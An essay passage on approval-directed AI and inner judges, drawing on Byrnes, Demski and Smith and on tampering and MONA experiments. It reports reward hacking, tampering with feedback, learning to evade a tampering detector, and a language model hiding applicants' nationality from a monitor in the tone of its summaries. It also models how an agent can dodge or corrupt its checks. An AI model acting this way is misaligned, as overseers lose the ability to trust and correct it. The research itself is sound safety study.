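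The example also depends on what Hugh values. Suppose Alex instead admired a card sharp who considers a clever trick the highest compliment between players. Alex's model of the card sharp might predict that he would approve of the plan to deceive him. Scoring a plan by the judge's present standards therefore protects the judge from manipulation only if manipulation violates those standards.

### Approval Reward and pride

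To explain Alex's discomfort, Byrnes proposes that the brain has an innate drive called Approval Reward. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he describes it as a special case of a general response to other people's feelings. Thinking that a friend feels pleasure is rewarding, so we want friends to feel pleasure when they think about us, which is a desire for approval. Disapproval produces negative reward in the same way. The reward is largest when the other person seems both friendly and important, which is why a thirteen-year-old may copy a seventeen-year-old's clothes and ignore a forty-year-old's.

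This drive leads to pride. It responds most strongly when the other person is present, but the reward circuit also responds, more weakly, to thoughts that resemble such an encounter, including the thought of how an admired person would react. When people think about themselves, they tend to imagine how they look to others. If their friends admire honesty, the thought "I am being honest" therefore brings a small reward even when nobody is watching. Byrnes guesses that some people get these small rewards 10,000 times a day. When someone he respects compliments one of his essays, he wants to reread it at once, and he thinks this is because he is imagining that person enjoying each paragraph.

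A critic's prediction usually falls if the reward never comes. In Byrnes's account, however, the thought of approval triggers the reward circuit itself, so the person gets a reward even though no approval follows. Approval Reward also differs from the reward button because it depends on what the agent is thinking, which Byrnes points out is available to our own reward function but not to our friends. If a robot instead gets a reward whenever someone notices it following a rule, he expects it to learn a desire to be noticed following the rule, which it can satisfy while cheating in private.

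Approval Reward remains a hypothesis. Byrnes expects it to depend on small groups of cells in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, but nobody has identified them. His evidence is mostly that the idea would explain a lot of ordinary behaviour, such as seeking credit, avoiding blame and following fashions. A rival theory attributes much of this to a desire for future prestige, and Byrnes admits that the two make more or less the same predictions about behaviour.

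The difference could matter a great deal in a powerful AI. Byrnes presents a debate between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist argues that an AI that wanted people's admiration would brainwash them into adoring it, then alter their brains so that they could adore it more. The optimist replies that Approval Reward also produces another kind of desire. Some people act in ways that Jesus or a cartoon character would approve of, and nobody tries to brainwash a cartoon character. Byrnes thinks that Approval Reward produces both kinds of desire, so a designer who copied it would get the wish to impress people along with the pride.

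His account of his own honesty shows how hard it is to separate the two. When he is tempted to say something untrue, he imagines being caught and feels ashamed. This looks like fear of exposure, which an AI would not have if it were certain of escaping detection. But he is just as reluctant to lie when the other person wouldn't mind, and disagreeing with people in public hardly troubles him, even when he knows they will think less of him. He concludes that he mainly fears failing at something he takes pride in. This is one person's introspection, and Smith would have warned that people are biased about their own motives.

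### When the model comes apart from the person

Alex knows Hugh from a limited number of conversations, so his model of Hugh could be wrong about anything they never discussed. Demski describes a deeper form of the problem, which more examples of the same kind can't fix. In his example, an AI learns what counts as building a bridge from cases that people have labelled. The intended rule is "there is a bridge", but the rule "people labelled this case as a bridge when they trained the system" always fits the labels at least as well, because it also fits the labellers' mistakes. Adding negative examples doesn't help, since people must label those too.

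The same applies to a model of Hugh. Suppose Alex has won Hugh's approval a hundred times, ninety times by being honest and ten by seeming honest when he wasn't. The rule "Hugh approves of honesty" fits ninety cases, while the rule "Hugh approves of what looks honest to him" fits all hundred. A judge that has learned the second rule will give a high score to a well-hidden lie. It accurately predicts how Hugh reacts to what he is shown, but the approval-directed agent needs a prediction of what Hugh would think if he saw the whole plan.

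Demski tentatively suggests having people assess the rules themselves as well as label cases. One way would be to ask them about imaginary worlds where nobody labels anything. A bridge in such a world is still a bridge, so people's answers would distinguish the two rules. Someone could also ask Hugh what he thinks of a lie he would never discover. But the AI would have to express what it has learned in a form that people can understand, which Demski regards as a large problem in its own right.

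### Ideas that the judge would not understand

A modelled judge also limits the agent's abilities. An AI trying to invent new kinds of nanotechnology may consider ideas that its supervisor wouldn't understand, and an accurate model of the supervisor couldn't usefully evaluate them. The supervisor's lack of understanding does less harm when the supervisor is outside the AI and rates the finished result, because the AI can then use ideas that the supervisor couldn't have assessed.

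Byrnes's human examples suggest a partial reply. A physicist may take pride in working in a way Jesus would approve of, although Jesus never evaluated string theory. The imagined judge assesses the physicist's character, while the physicist evaluates the physics. An AI could likewise use ordinary means to decide whether a design would work, and use a modelled judge to decide whether it was being honest about the design.

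This division of labour fails when the moral question depends on the technical one. Suppose an AI tells its supervisor that a design is safe but leaves out a condition under which it would fail. The judge has to know that the condition matters to see that the omission is dishonest. If the AI's model of the supervisor includes only the supervisor's own knowledge, it won't detect the omission. If designers add more knowledge, it becomes a model of an idealised supervisor, whose opinions nobody can check by asking the real one. Byrnes offers no solution to this, and doesn't claim to have a full plan for building such an AI.

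### Wei Dai's objection

Wei Dai, who writes about philosophy and AI risk, raised a more basic difficulty in a discussion with Byrnes. If imagined approval drifts away from what is actually good, no feedback loop corrects it. Wei Dai also couldn't think of anyone working on philosophy or long-term strategy whose main motive was the approval of fictional or historical figures. They seem mostly to want approval from living people.

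Byrnes replied that what people mainly do doesn't matter much. If a few people sometimes act from pride when they are sure nobody will find out, or even when they expect the people they care about most to despise them for it, a brain can work that way, and researchers can try to learn how. He describes the human examples as case studies for understanding motivation, not as designs to copy.

This answers the doubt about whether imagined approval can motivate anyone. The feedback loop is still missing, though, because a person can sincerely follow a judge who has gone wrong. Wei Dai adds that people may do good partly because their abilities are limited. If an AI were safe only because its makers had limited its intelligence, someone else could copy the design and remove the limit.

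Alex's model of Hugh can differ from the real Hugh. This is an estimation gap, and Alex can narrow it by asking Hugh. Hugh's opinions can also differ from what is good, which is a specification gap that asking Hugh won't narrow. If the judge is a cartoon character, an admirer can't ask the character anything but can still reread the comics to check their model of the character.

How much correction people need is uncertain. In Byrnes's debate, the pessimist argues that pride lasts only with occasional real experiences of winning approval or being caught out, since people start behaving badly or irrationally when they are isolated or hold unchecked power. The optimist answers that Lee Kuan Yew stayed fairly sane and humble through thirty years of great power in Singapore, and that designers might be able to adjust whatever makes the experiences necessary. Lee's example can't settle this, especially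 as he didn't have absolute power and met other people every day. Byrnes concludes that some motives of this kind could survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only with the right setup.

He has also compared the persistence of shame to the fear of a spider. Someone sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside may stay anxious even knowing it can't get out. In the same way, knowing that nobody will find out doesn't immediately remove the discomfort of breaking a norm. The comparison supports only a short-term effect. Whether the discomfort lasts depends on whether later experience updates the judge, and designers face a dilemma over whether to allow those updates.

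Wei Dai asked whether very clever people choose mathematics because others can check the results more easily than in philosophy. Smith observed that mathematicians, who can be certain that a discovery is correct, often care little how the public receives it, while poets, who can never be sure of their merit, care a great deal. An agent most needs a modelled judge in fields like poetry, where it is also hardest to discover that the judge is wrong.

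### How a strict judge becomes permissive

An agent can start with a strict judge and, without intending to corrupt it, end up with one that approves of nearly everything the agent does. Each of the following changes can happen because it feels better than the alternative, or because training reinforces it.

**Finding conduct the judge misjudges.** Hugh hates lies, but Alex may never have heard him discuss a graph that uses true numbers to give a false impression. If the Hugh that Alex imagines objects only to false statements, he will accept the graph. Alex can exploit this error without looking for a loophole. He thinks of several ways to impress Hugh, discards those that make him uncomfortable, and keeps the graph because it doesn't. As with the reward models of Gao and colleagues, the more options he considers, the more likely it is that the winning one exploits an error.

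A judge can also approve every step in a sequence without assessing the whole. The pessimist in Byrnes's debate imagines an AI that wants people to feel as much pleasure as possible but also wants to follow social norms. It might shift the norms gradually until they allow what it originally wanted. The optimist replies that a judge needn't be short-sighted and could object to the pattern. That is right if the agent shows the judge the pattern, but an agent that asks only for approval of individual actions, as Demski describes, may never do so.

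According to Byrnes, another person's disapproval doesn't hurt when we aren't thinking about them, when we see them as unimportant or as an enemy, or when we wrongly believe they are pleased. Because disapproval is unpleasant, we have a motive to bring these conditions about.

Training could have the same effect. Suppose an action brings a reward of 0.5 and imagined disapproval of it subtracts 1. The agent gets −0.5 if it consults the judge and acts anyway, but +0.5 if it acts without consulting. Training that reinforces high reward will favour not consulting, unless it also teaches the agent to give up the action. When the agent expects approval, consulting the judge brings extra reward, so it may learn to consult only then. If half its actions deserve approval and it always predicts the verdict correctly, every verdict it hears will be favourable even though half its actions are still bad.

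*Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) describes a similar strategy in an agent that learns its values from a programmer. This agent may avoid a question whose answer would change its values, like the agent that asked neither parent about its career because both would say "doctor". It may also phrase the question in a way that it expects will get a different answer. Designers can't prevent this by starting the agent without values, because it would then have no motive to do anything, including learn.

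This strategy is harder to use with an inner judge. An agent can predict a programmer's answer without asking, but to predict a modelled judge's answer it has to run the model, which amounts to consulting the judge. To avoid the verdict, the agent has to stop earlier, at the first sign that the verdict might be bad. This fits Smith's description of people turning away from the circumstances that would produce a bad verdict, and so never reaching it.

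Smith observes that when a real person approves of what we did, their approval confirms our own. This is reasonable because another person may notice what we missed. A modelled judge's approval is also some evidence if the model is good, but it is much weaker evidence if the agent has worked to obtain it. Suppose the judge approves of 90% of good plans and 20% of bad ones, and half of all plans are good. One approval then raises the probability that a plan is good from 50% to 82%. But if the agent describes each plan in up to twenty ways, stopping when one wins approval, and the judge's errors are independent across descriptions, 99% of bad plans will pass. Approval then leaves the probability at about 50%, though an agent that forgets the failed attempts will still estimate it at 82%.

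The agent can also mistake imagined verdicts for memories of real ones. Suppose Hugh has heard ten of Alex's exaggerated stories and liked two, so Alex puts the chance of approval at 20%. On ten later occasions, Alex imagines Hugh in an unusually good mood and enjoying the story. If Alex counts these imagined reactions as evidence, he now has twelve approvals in twenty cases, or 60%. The real Hugh would have to disapprove forty times in a row to bring the estimate back to 20%. The predictors in Byrnes's account of phobias could also supply their own labels, but their error only persisted, whereas Alex's grows because he imagines the reactions he would like.

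### Changing whom one admires

An agent can also get a more lenient judge by coming to admire someone else. Byrnes notes that if your friends disapprove of your interests, talking to them about those interests becomes unpleasant. You may stop doing so, lose touch with them and find new friends who think the interests are wonderful. Powerful people can go further and surround themselves with flatterers. Even frank advisers may become flatterers, because they want approval from someone important. The powerful person has then helped to create the nearby, indulgent spectator that Smith describes.

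In *Notes on technical alignment*, Byrnes distinguishes two ways someone can come to take pride in a trait, using the example of Bob, who becomes a proud wine connoisseur. In the "person-first" pathway, Bob's friends or favourite celebrities admire people who know about wine, so Bob learns about wine and enjoys their real or imagined approval. In the "desire-first" pathway, Bob loves drinking wine. He gets excited when he meets someone else who loves it, and so comes to admire them. Approval Reward then makes him proud of his knowledge, because the people he now admires would think well of it.

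Byrnes suspects that a second mechanism contributes to the desire-first pathway. Bob's own pleasure in wine may affect his sense of what other people feel, so that he half expects them to share it. Byrnes once described this as a mistaken belief that other minds are like one's own. He now leans towards a kind of cross-talk between thoughts that doesn't depend on a false belief, though he is still unsure which account is right. If the effect did depend on a false belief, a very intelligent AI would soon notice the error and the effect would disappear.

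Byrnes thinks the desire-first pathway could be useful for making an AI safe, even though the AI must already have the desire, because a harmless desire could lead to a valuable kind of pride. Someone who hates being confused and loves understanding things may come to admire people who explain things clearly and truthfully, and then take pride in being clear and truthful with others. Almost any agent with goals has reason to avoid confusion, so disliking it wouldn't make an AI safe by itself, but honesty towards people would be more useful. Byrnes explains his own scruples about honesty this way, and admits that he may like the idea partly because it resembles him.

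Byrnes is less hopeful about the person-first pathway. Designers could choose whose approval an AI wants, for example with a classifier that recognises Hugh in video, but they would have much less control over which of Hugh's opinions it learned to care about. Hugh would be pleased whenever he approved, even when the AI hadn't been honest, so the AI would probably learn to come across well. This is the same difficulty as with Demski's bridge labels. Byrnes also expects an AI to learn to seem honest before it learns to be honest, because seeming honest affects people's reactions more directly. Freezing its motives early would therefore probably not preserve a motive to be honest.

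Byrnes presents the desire-first pathway as a possible source of good traits and does not discuss what it might do to a judge that is already good. But we can infer from his mechanism that the pathway can also shift the judge towards whatever the agent already wants. If liking something leads an agent to admire people who also like it, and the people it admires shape its imagined judge, then the agent's desires influence the standard by which it judges those desires.

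Suppose Alex enjoys exaggerating his stories, and his imagined judge combines the views of two people in proportion to how much he admires them. Hugh scores exaggeration at −1. Gus, who loves a tall tale, scores it at +1. Alex starts with 90% of his admiration on Hugh, so the judge's score is −0.9 + 0.1 = −0.8. Each month the fun of swapping stories multiplies his admiration for Gus by 1.5, while his admiration for Hugh stays the same. With these invented numbers, the judge changes as follows:

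| Months | Gus's share of Alex's admiration | Judge's score for exaggerating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | −0.80 |
| 3 | 27% | −0.45 |
| 6 | 56% | +0.12 |
| 12 | 94% | +0.87 |

This is judge drift, because Alex's judge has become more favourable while his conduct has not improved. Neither Hugh nor Gus has changed his mind, and Alex's models of both men may be perfectly accurate. He may consult his judge before every story and report its verdict honestly. Asking Hugh would not restore the original verdict, because Alex now gives little weight to Hugh's opinion.

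Current-function evaluation would protect Alex if he saw the change coming. In the first month, his imagined judge is mostly Hugh, and would give a low score to a plan to spend a year with Gus until exaggeration seemed admirable. But Alex only considers spending an evening with an amusing friend, and Hugh wouldn't object to that.

How far the imagined judge's standards shift, and in which direction, depends on the desire that drives the admiration. Someone who loves applause will tend to admire people who applaud. Someone who hates being confused has a reason to admire people who point out mistakes, including the admirer's own, so their imagined judge may grow stricter. This is a point in favour of starting from a dislike of confusion, as Byrnes would. The advantage would be smaller if that dislike led the agent to admire people who merely sound certain, since a confident wrong answer can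 relieve confusion as quickly as a correct one.

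## Keeping the judge tied to outside evidence

A modelled judge that drifts needs correction from outside the agent, but the corrections also have flaws. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes describes a dilemma for an AI whose immediate feelings about honesty come from a system that labels conduct as honest or dishonest. If the AI keeps learning from new labels, it will eventually meet situations, such as those that new technology creates, where the labels differ from what its designers meant, and it will come to want whatever the labels reward. If it later stops learning from labels, its feelings will stay attached to old concepts, which will lose their original meaning as its understanding of the world changes.

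Byrnes admits that he kept going in circles, rejecting one design because of one side of the dilemma and then rejecting its replacement because of the other. He now thinks both problems are unavoidable, for people too, and that if he has to choose, the learning should mostly continue, as it does in people. He also hopes to postpone part of the problem by having the AI work on it before the world changes much. That would only partly help, since he thinks hard thinking about philosophy can overturn an agent's concepts even without new technology.

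### Why a fixed concept stops working

*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* explains why a frozen concept would fail. A concept such as helpfulness is a bundle of associations that usually agree but can conflict in unfamiliar cases. For example, talking an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith fits some associations of helpfulness and contradicts others. A person facing such a case would consider it from several angles and notice how each one felt. An AI with a frozen concept would have no new reactions to guide it. Byrnes suggests that it might settle on a preference almost at random, or dislike every option and do nothing. It might also form new concepts that carry no value for it, and so become indifferent.

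He thinks people underestimate this problem because of how they use words like "flourishing". When people ask whether a strange future would count as human flourishing, they consult their own moral reactions, so the concept seems to cover any case, but the AI would have only the concept to go on.

One objection is that language models already give sensible answers about bizarre science-fiction futures. Byrnes replies that these futures are not really new to the models, because the internet is full of such stories and people's reactions to them. A commenter on the essay disagrees, arguing that language models can use moral intuitions from their training to reason in detail about somewhat unfamiliar cases. The two disagree about how far those intuitions generalize, and neither proposes a test.

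Designers could also look for a concept so precise that no discovery would make its meaning unclear. Byrnes doesn't know of one that a powerful AI could safely pursue single-mindedly and that would also help protect the world from other AIs.

### How much outside evidence a judge needs

If the judge keeps learning, the source of its labels matters, and an invented model shows how much. Let b be the judge's leniency, or how far its scores exceed what the conduct deserves. In each round, a share f of its training labels comes from outside and is correct. The rest are the judge's own scores, raised by a small amount d. This increase could come from wishful imagining, as when Alex pictured Hugh in a good mood, or from training that favours high grades, as in the language models whose own grades set their reward.

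The average label is then too high by (1 − f)(b + d). With learning rate η (eta), each round moves the leniency part of the way towards that figure, so b changes by

η[(1 − f)d − fb]

The judge's own labels push the leniency up by (1 − f)d and the outside labels pull it down by fb. The two balance at

b = (1 − f)d / f

With η = 0.1 and d = 0.1, a judge that starts with no leniency develops as follows:

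| Share of outside labels | After 10 rounds | After 100 | After 1,000 | Final leniency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| 20% | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.4 |
| 5% | 0.09 | 0.75 | 1.89 | 1.9 |
| None | 0.10 | 1.00 | 10.00 | No limit |

If scores normally run from −1 to +1 and exaggerating deserves −1, a judge that gets half its labels from outside ends up scoring it at −0.9, while one that gets only one label in twenty from outside ends up at +0.9, which is strong approval. Without outside labels, the judge's leniency grows by 0.01 every round and never levels off.

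After ten rounds, the judge with 5% outside labels has a leniency of 0.09 and the judge with none has 0.10, so an engineer testing them at that point could hardly tell which one would eventually settle. The judge with 5% outside labels also takes about 140 rounds to get halfway to its final leniency.

These results depend on d being above zero. If the judge's own labels repeated its scores, any nonzero share of outside labels would eventually remove the leniency, just as outside labels slowly reduced the spider phobia. The model also treats all conduct alike, so it can understate the leniency. If half of an agent's labels came from outside but none of those covered its expense claims, f would be zero for expense claims, and the leniency there would grow without limit.

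### When the agent can affect the checks

An agent can lower f, the share of labels that come from outside, by avoiding the people who check it. Lowering f by 0.01 raises the final leniency by only 0.004 when half the labels come from outside, but by 0.5 when 5% do. So an agent that benefits from a lenient judge gains most from avoiding a check when checks are already rare.

Avoidance can also reinforce itself, even if Alex doesn't plan it. Alex might start by getting a fifth of his labels from the real Hugh, then get fewer from him as the imagined Hugh becomes more lenient. If f, the share of labels from the real Hugh, falls by 0.1 for each unit of leniency, the judge's leniency settles at 0.63 instead of 0.4. If f falls by 0.2 per unit, the leniency never settles. It reaches 1, where Alex stops seeing the real Hugh altogether, and keeps climbing.

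The agent could instead keep the checks and corrupt them. If outside labels are too high by an amount e, the final leniency becomes

(1 − f)d / f + e

If Alex's flattering account of events makes Hugh's verdicts 0.5 too high, Alex's judge ends up 0.5 more lenient, however often he asks Hugh. More frequent checks make up for avoidance, but they don't correct verdicts that Alex has corrupted.

If designers could build an uninfluenceable learning process, the agent would be unable to influence e. Designers could also use the current judge to screen labels, much as Modification-Considering Value Learning screens experience. This might keep out some corrupted labels, but a judge that was already lenient could also reject correct ones.

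### Learning only when a real person is present

A designer could stop the judge from learning from its own scores. Smith thought that our inner judge often needs a real spectator to wake it, and Byrnes proposes in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* that human compassion works partly on a similar principle. The brain has inborn ways to detect other people from faces, voices and certain kinds of touch, and a learned model picks up further signs that another person is involved. On his account, this model updates only while the inborn detectors are responding to a real person. At other times it stays fixed, but it still responds to thoughts of people who are far away. Most people therefore don't gradually stop caring about absent friends, even when they could profit from harming them.

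Byrnes illustrates this with a thought experiment. An all-powerful being offers him a small bubble tea for his spouse if he presses a button that would vaporise a planet of billions of happy aliens. The planet is so far away that no one would ever find out. He wouldn't press the button, because the thought of the aliens dying is immediately unpleasant to him. He contrasts himself with an AI whose reward depends only on visible behaviour. Each time the AI breaks a rule unnoticed and benefits, training strengthens its tendency to break rules, and harm to the victims doesn't lower its reward.

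In the leniency model, this remedy removes the term (1 − f)d. Each round then changes b by −ηfb on average, so any share of outside labels above zero eventually brings the leniency to zero. If outside labels stop, the leniency stays constant instead of growing.

Even with this remedy, the agent's concepts keep changing between visits. If those changes add 0.001 to the judge's error each round, the error settles at 0.001/(ηf), which is 0.02 when half the labels come from outside and 0.2 when 5% do. A frozen judge's error would reach 1 after 1,000 rounds. Occasional contact is therefore far better than none, provided the visits cover the new cases.

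Pausing also preserves bad reactions as readily as good ones, as in Byrnes's account of phobias. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he says he had overstated the connection between pausing and kindness. The aliens are protected because his reward depends on whether he believes they are happy.

A person's presence doesn't guarantee a good label either. The commenter on the earlier essay says that, for most of history, people lived alongside slaves, saw their suffering every day and didn't object. That is too sweeping, since slaves themselves objected, but it shows that direct contact can leave a person's moral reactions uncorrected for a lifetime. The commenter credits culture and reasoning with much of the compassion that Byrnes attributes to instinct. An AI with this kind of switch would also need a detector for real people that it couldn't trigger with a recording.

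### Feedback on an action the agent did not take

An agent may be able to tamper with feedback even when it comes from a real supervisor. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) propose a way to stop training from rewarding this tampering. At each step, their agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks the supervisor about the other, called the query. Training then makes the query more or less likely, depending on the supervisor's approval. Because the approval already accounts for an action's long-term consequences, the agent maximises it one step at a time, with a discount factor of zero.

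Suppose the delivery robot can either deliver a parcel, which deserves a score of 1, or shake the machine that transmits the manager's scores, which deserves 0. Shaking the machine adds 10 to whatever score it transmits. If the manager scores the action the robot carries out, shaking gets 10 and delivering gets 1. If the manager instead scores an action chosen independently of the one carried out, and the robot shakes the machine on half its steps, every scored action gets an extra 5 on average. Delivering then averages 6 and shaking averages 5, and this 1-point difference stays the same however often the robot shakes the machine.

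In general, let k be the query, δ(s, k) the supervisor's true approval of it in state s, and c the distortion that the executed action causes. The average update to the policy is

E[(δ(s, k) + c) ∇_θ log π(k|s)] = E[δ(s, k) ∇_θ log π(k|s)]

The distortion e drops out because it is independent of the query, just as subtracting a baseline doesn't bias the policy gradient. Decoupling therefore preserves the ranking of the actions and removes the agent's reward for making e larger. It does not protect the judge's absolute scores, because the labels may still be too high by e.

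Uesato and colleagues tested the method in REALab, a simulated 3D world where feedback reaches the agent through objects it can move. The distance between two blocks encodes each score, so an agent that pushes a block changes its own feedback. In the main task, small apples earn 1 point each, and a large apple behind a locked door earns 10 and ends the episode. The best plan is to gather the small apples, unlock the door by standing on a sensor, and take the large one. An episode counted as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

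The supervisor was a network that had learned the value of each action from secure rewards. It made no attempt to penalise tampering. The results are averages over two training runs per agent, with 5,000 test episodes:

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the executed action, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
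| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the executed action, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with secure rewards had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% is a rough estimate of how often an agent disturbs them by accident. Decoupled policy gradient matched that rate. But most of the improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning came from having the agent maximise the supervisor's approval one step at a time, even without decoupling. This agent still tampered when it came across the blocks on its way to the apples, but it did not seek them out. Adding decoupling cut the remaining tampering by a half to two-thirds.

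Penalizing tampering can fail if the agent learns to evade the detector. When Uesato and colleagues tested the tampering detector on an ordinary agent that had not trained against it, the detector caught every episode with tampering. An agent that trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

The supervisor in these experiments already knew how to do the task. A human supervisor would have to judge actions that the agent never carries out, so nobody would see their results. Uesato and colleagues leave open how to get accurate approval.

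The proof also assumes that tampering changes the scores of all queries equally. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails for actions they call self-aggrandising, which raise the score for queries about themselves. If shaking the machine added 10 only when the query was about shaking, and the robot shook it with probability p, queries about shaking would average 10p and queries about delivering would still average 1. Training would discourage shaking if the robot did it less than 10% of the time, and encourage it above that. Uesato and colleagues similarly suspect, but do not prove, that the method can work while self-aggrandising actions are rare.

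This exception matters a lot for a modelled judge. If Alex persuades Hugh that exaggeration is harmless, he changes Hugh's answer to the very question Alex cares about. Asking Hugh about a different action at random moments wouldn't remove the benefit of persuading him.

### Approval one step at a time

Ordinary reinforcement learning can also reward an agent for preparing a better score later, for instance by avoiding a strict reviewer this week so that its judge is kinder next week. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method that does not. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, the agent maximises

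r_I + r_A

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer looks ahead, but training never passes later rewards back to earlier actions. The agent can therefore learn a long plan only if each step looks useful to the overseer in advance.

Farquhar and colleagues use a causal influence diagram to show that this leaves the agent with an incentive to influence the present state, the immediate reward and the present approval, but not later states or rewards. In the leniency model, it gains nothing now from a smaller f or a larger e in later rounds. A judge could still drift as a side effect. Alex, for example, wasn't trying to change his standards when he spent an evening with Gus. The agent also still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the present action.

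The first experiment imitates an agent that helps write its own assessment. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another copy of the model scored whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA each had ten training runs, using 649 problems. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, such as ones that all had the same answer, and then programs that passed them without solving the problem. It earned more of the measured reward than with MONA, but its programs did worse on separate high-quality tests. Both methods used the same rewards, and the model also tried very simple tests during the MONA runs but did not learn to rely on them.

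Farquhar and colleagues told the model in its prompt that it was a bad programmer and should write an incorrect solution, so that there would be room for improvement. They think this affected what the model explored, so the size of the difference may not carry over to normal use.

In the second experiment, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it based only on the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, Welsh for acceptance and English for rejection, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. Over five runs, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher than should have been possible without using nationality, yet its penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale up to 1. When the researchers switched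 only the nationality, its accuracy fell sharply. The model trained with MONA reached about the best score possible without nationality, and the switch made no difference.

The ordinary agent had hidden the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summaries. For a teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113, the summary described her debts as very low relative to her income when she was Welsh, but warned that she had very little money to spare when she was English. The researchers think the model was already inclined not to mention nationality before training, because it still concealed nationality in one run where they accidentally rewarded mentioning it. This suggests that the monitor may not have taught the model to hide the information.

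The third experiment used a small grid where an agent earns 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera is supposed to end the episode after one box, but an agent can block its view with a box and score twice. With an accurate overseer, an agent that optimised only one step ahead pushed in a single box as intended, while one that optimised far enough ahead blocked the camera. When the researchers added noise to the overseer's estimates, agents had to optimise further ahead to do the task at all. Even with a lot of noise, some optimisation horizon gave good results without the cheating, but a designer outside a simulation would have to find that horizon.

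The overseer must also judge a plan without relying on how it turns out. In another version of the loan experiment, a frozen copy of the model finished the task, and the measured result determined approval. The agent soon learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries again, because the frozen copy responded to it. A prediction market could have the same problem, since traders might notice the hidden clue and correctly forecast a high score without mentioning that nobody wanted the agent to get it that way.

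Approving actions without using their observed outcomes can limit what an agent learns. MONA would find the best possible policy if the approval equalled the expected future reward under that policy, and it would do at least as well as an expert if the approval equalled the expected future reward under the expert's policy. But real overseers will miss some good plans. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which top players at first took for a blunder. A MONA agent would probably never learn such a move. The researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose mistakes people could still mostly find and correct.

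MONA also can't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, the model could write a program that recognised each test and returned the stored answer. Designers can divide the work into steps small enough to check, but Farquhar and colleagues do not know how small the steps would have to be for an agent far more capable than its overseer.

### When the outside judge is also mistaken

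The leniency model started with correct outside labels, and decoupled approval makes much the same assumption. But people make mistakes even when no agent interferes. Farquhar and colleagues cite sycophancy, in which a language model learns to tell users what they want to hear because people rate such answers highly. The model can earn that rating with a single answer, so MONA doesn't remove the incentive. Decoupling doesn't remove it either, because a person who likes flattery will approve of it whichever action the agent carries out.

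In the model, a person's honest mistake has the same effect as a corrupted label. It adds e to the leniency, and more checks only bring the judge closer to the person's mistaken view. The effect on the agent's behavior can be worse than the average mistake suggests, because the plan Hugh rates highest will tend to be one he overrates, like the best-looking of the ten routes from the lobby. If the plans are equally good, averaging the answers of 25 people with independent errors would cut this overestimate by four-fifths, but it would not reduce an error that all 25 share.

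Go players could discover that they were wrong about move 37 because the rules define winning exactly and the game had a result. Most conduct has no such result. When an agent proposes a plan that nobody understands, the plan may be brilliant or it may exploit a gap in people's judgement, and Farquhar and colleagues warn that people can't always tell which.

Moral mistakes are especially hard to find this way. An AI that followed the approval of slave owners would have learned to approve of slavery, and frequent checks with them would have confirmed that view. Byrnes describes a related dilemma about letting values drift. If designers lock in some present values, such as the belief that torture is wrong, they rule out moral progress, and the AI may break when technology and understanding change. If they don't, nobody can predict what the AI will want. Here too he leans towards leaving values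 open, and he expects the AI to use its foresight to preserve those it considers important. That might prevent the slow, unnoticed drift that affected Alex. But the AI would use its existing values to decide what to preserve, so it could keep a mistake it shared with the people who checked it.
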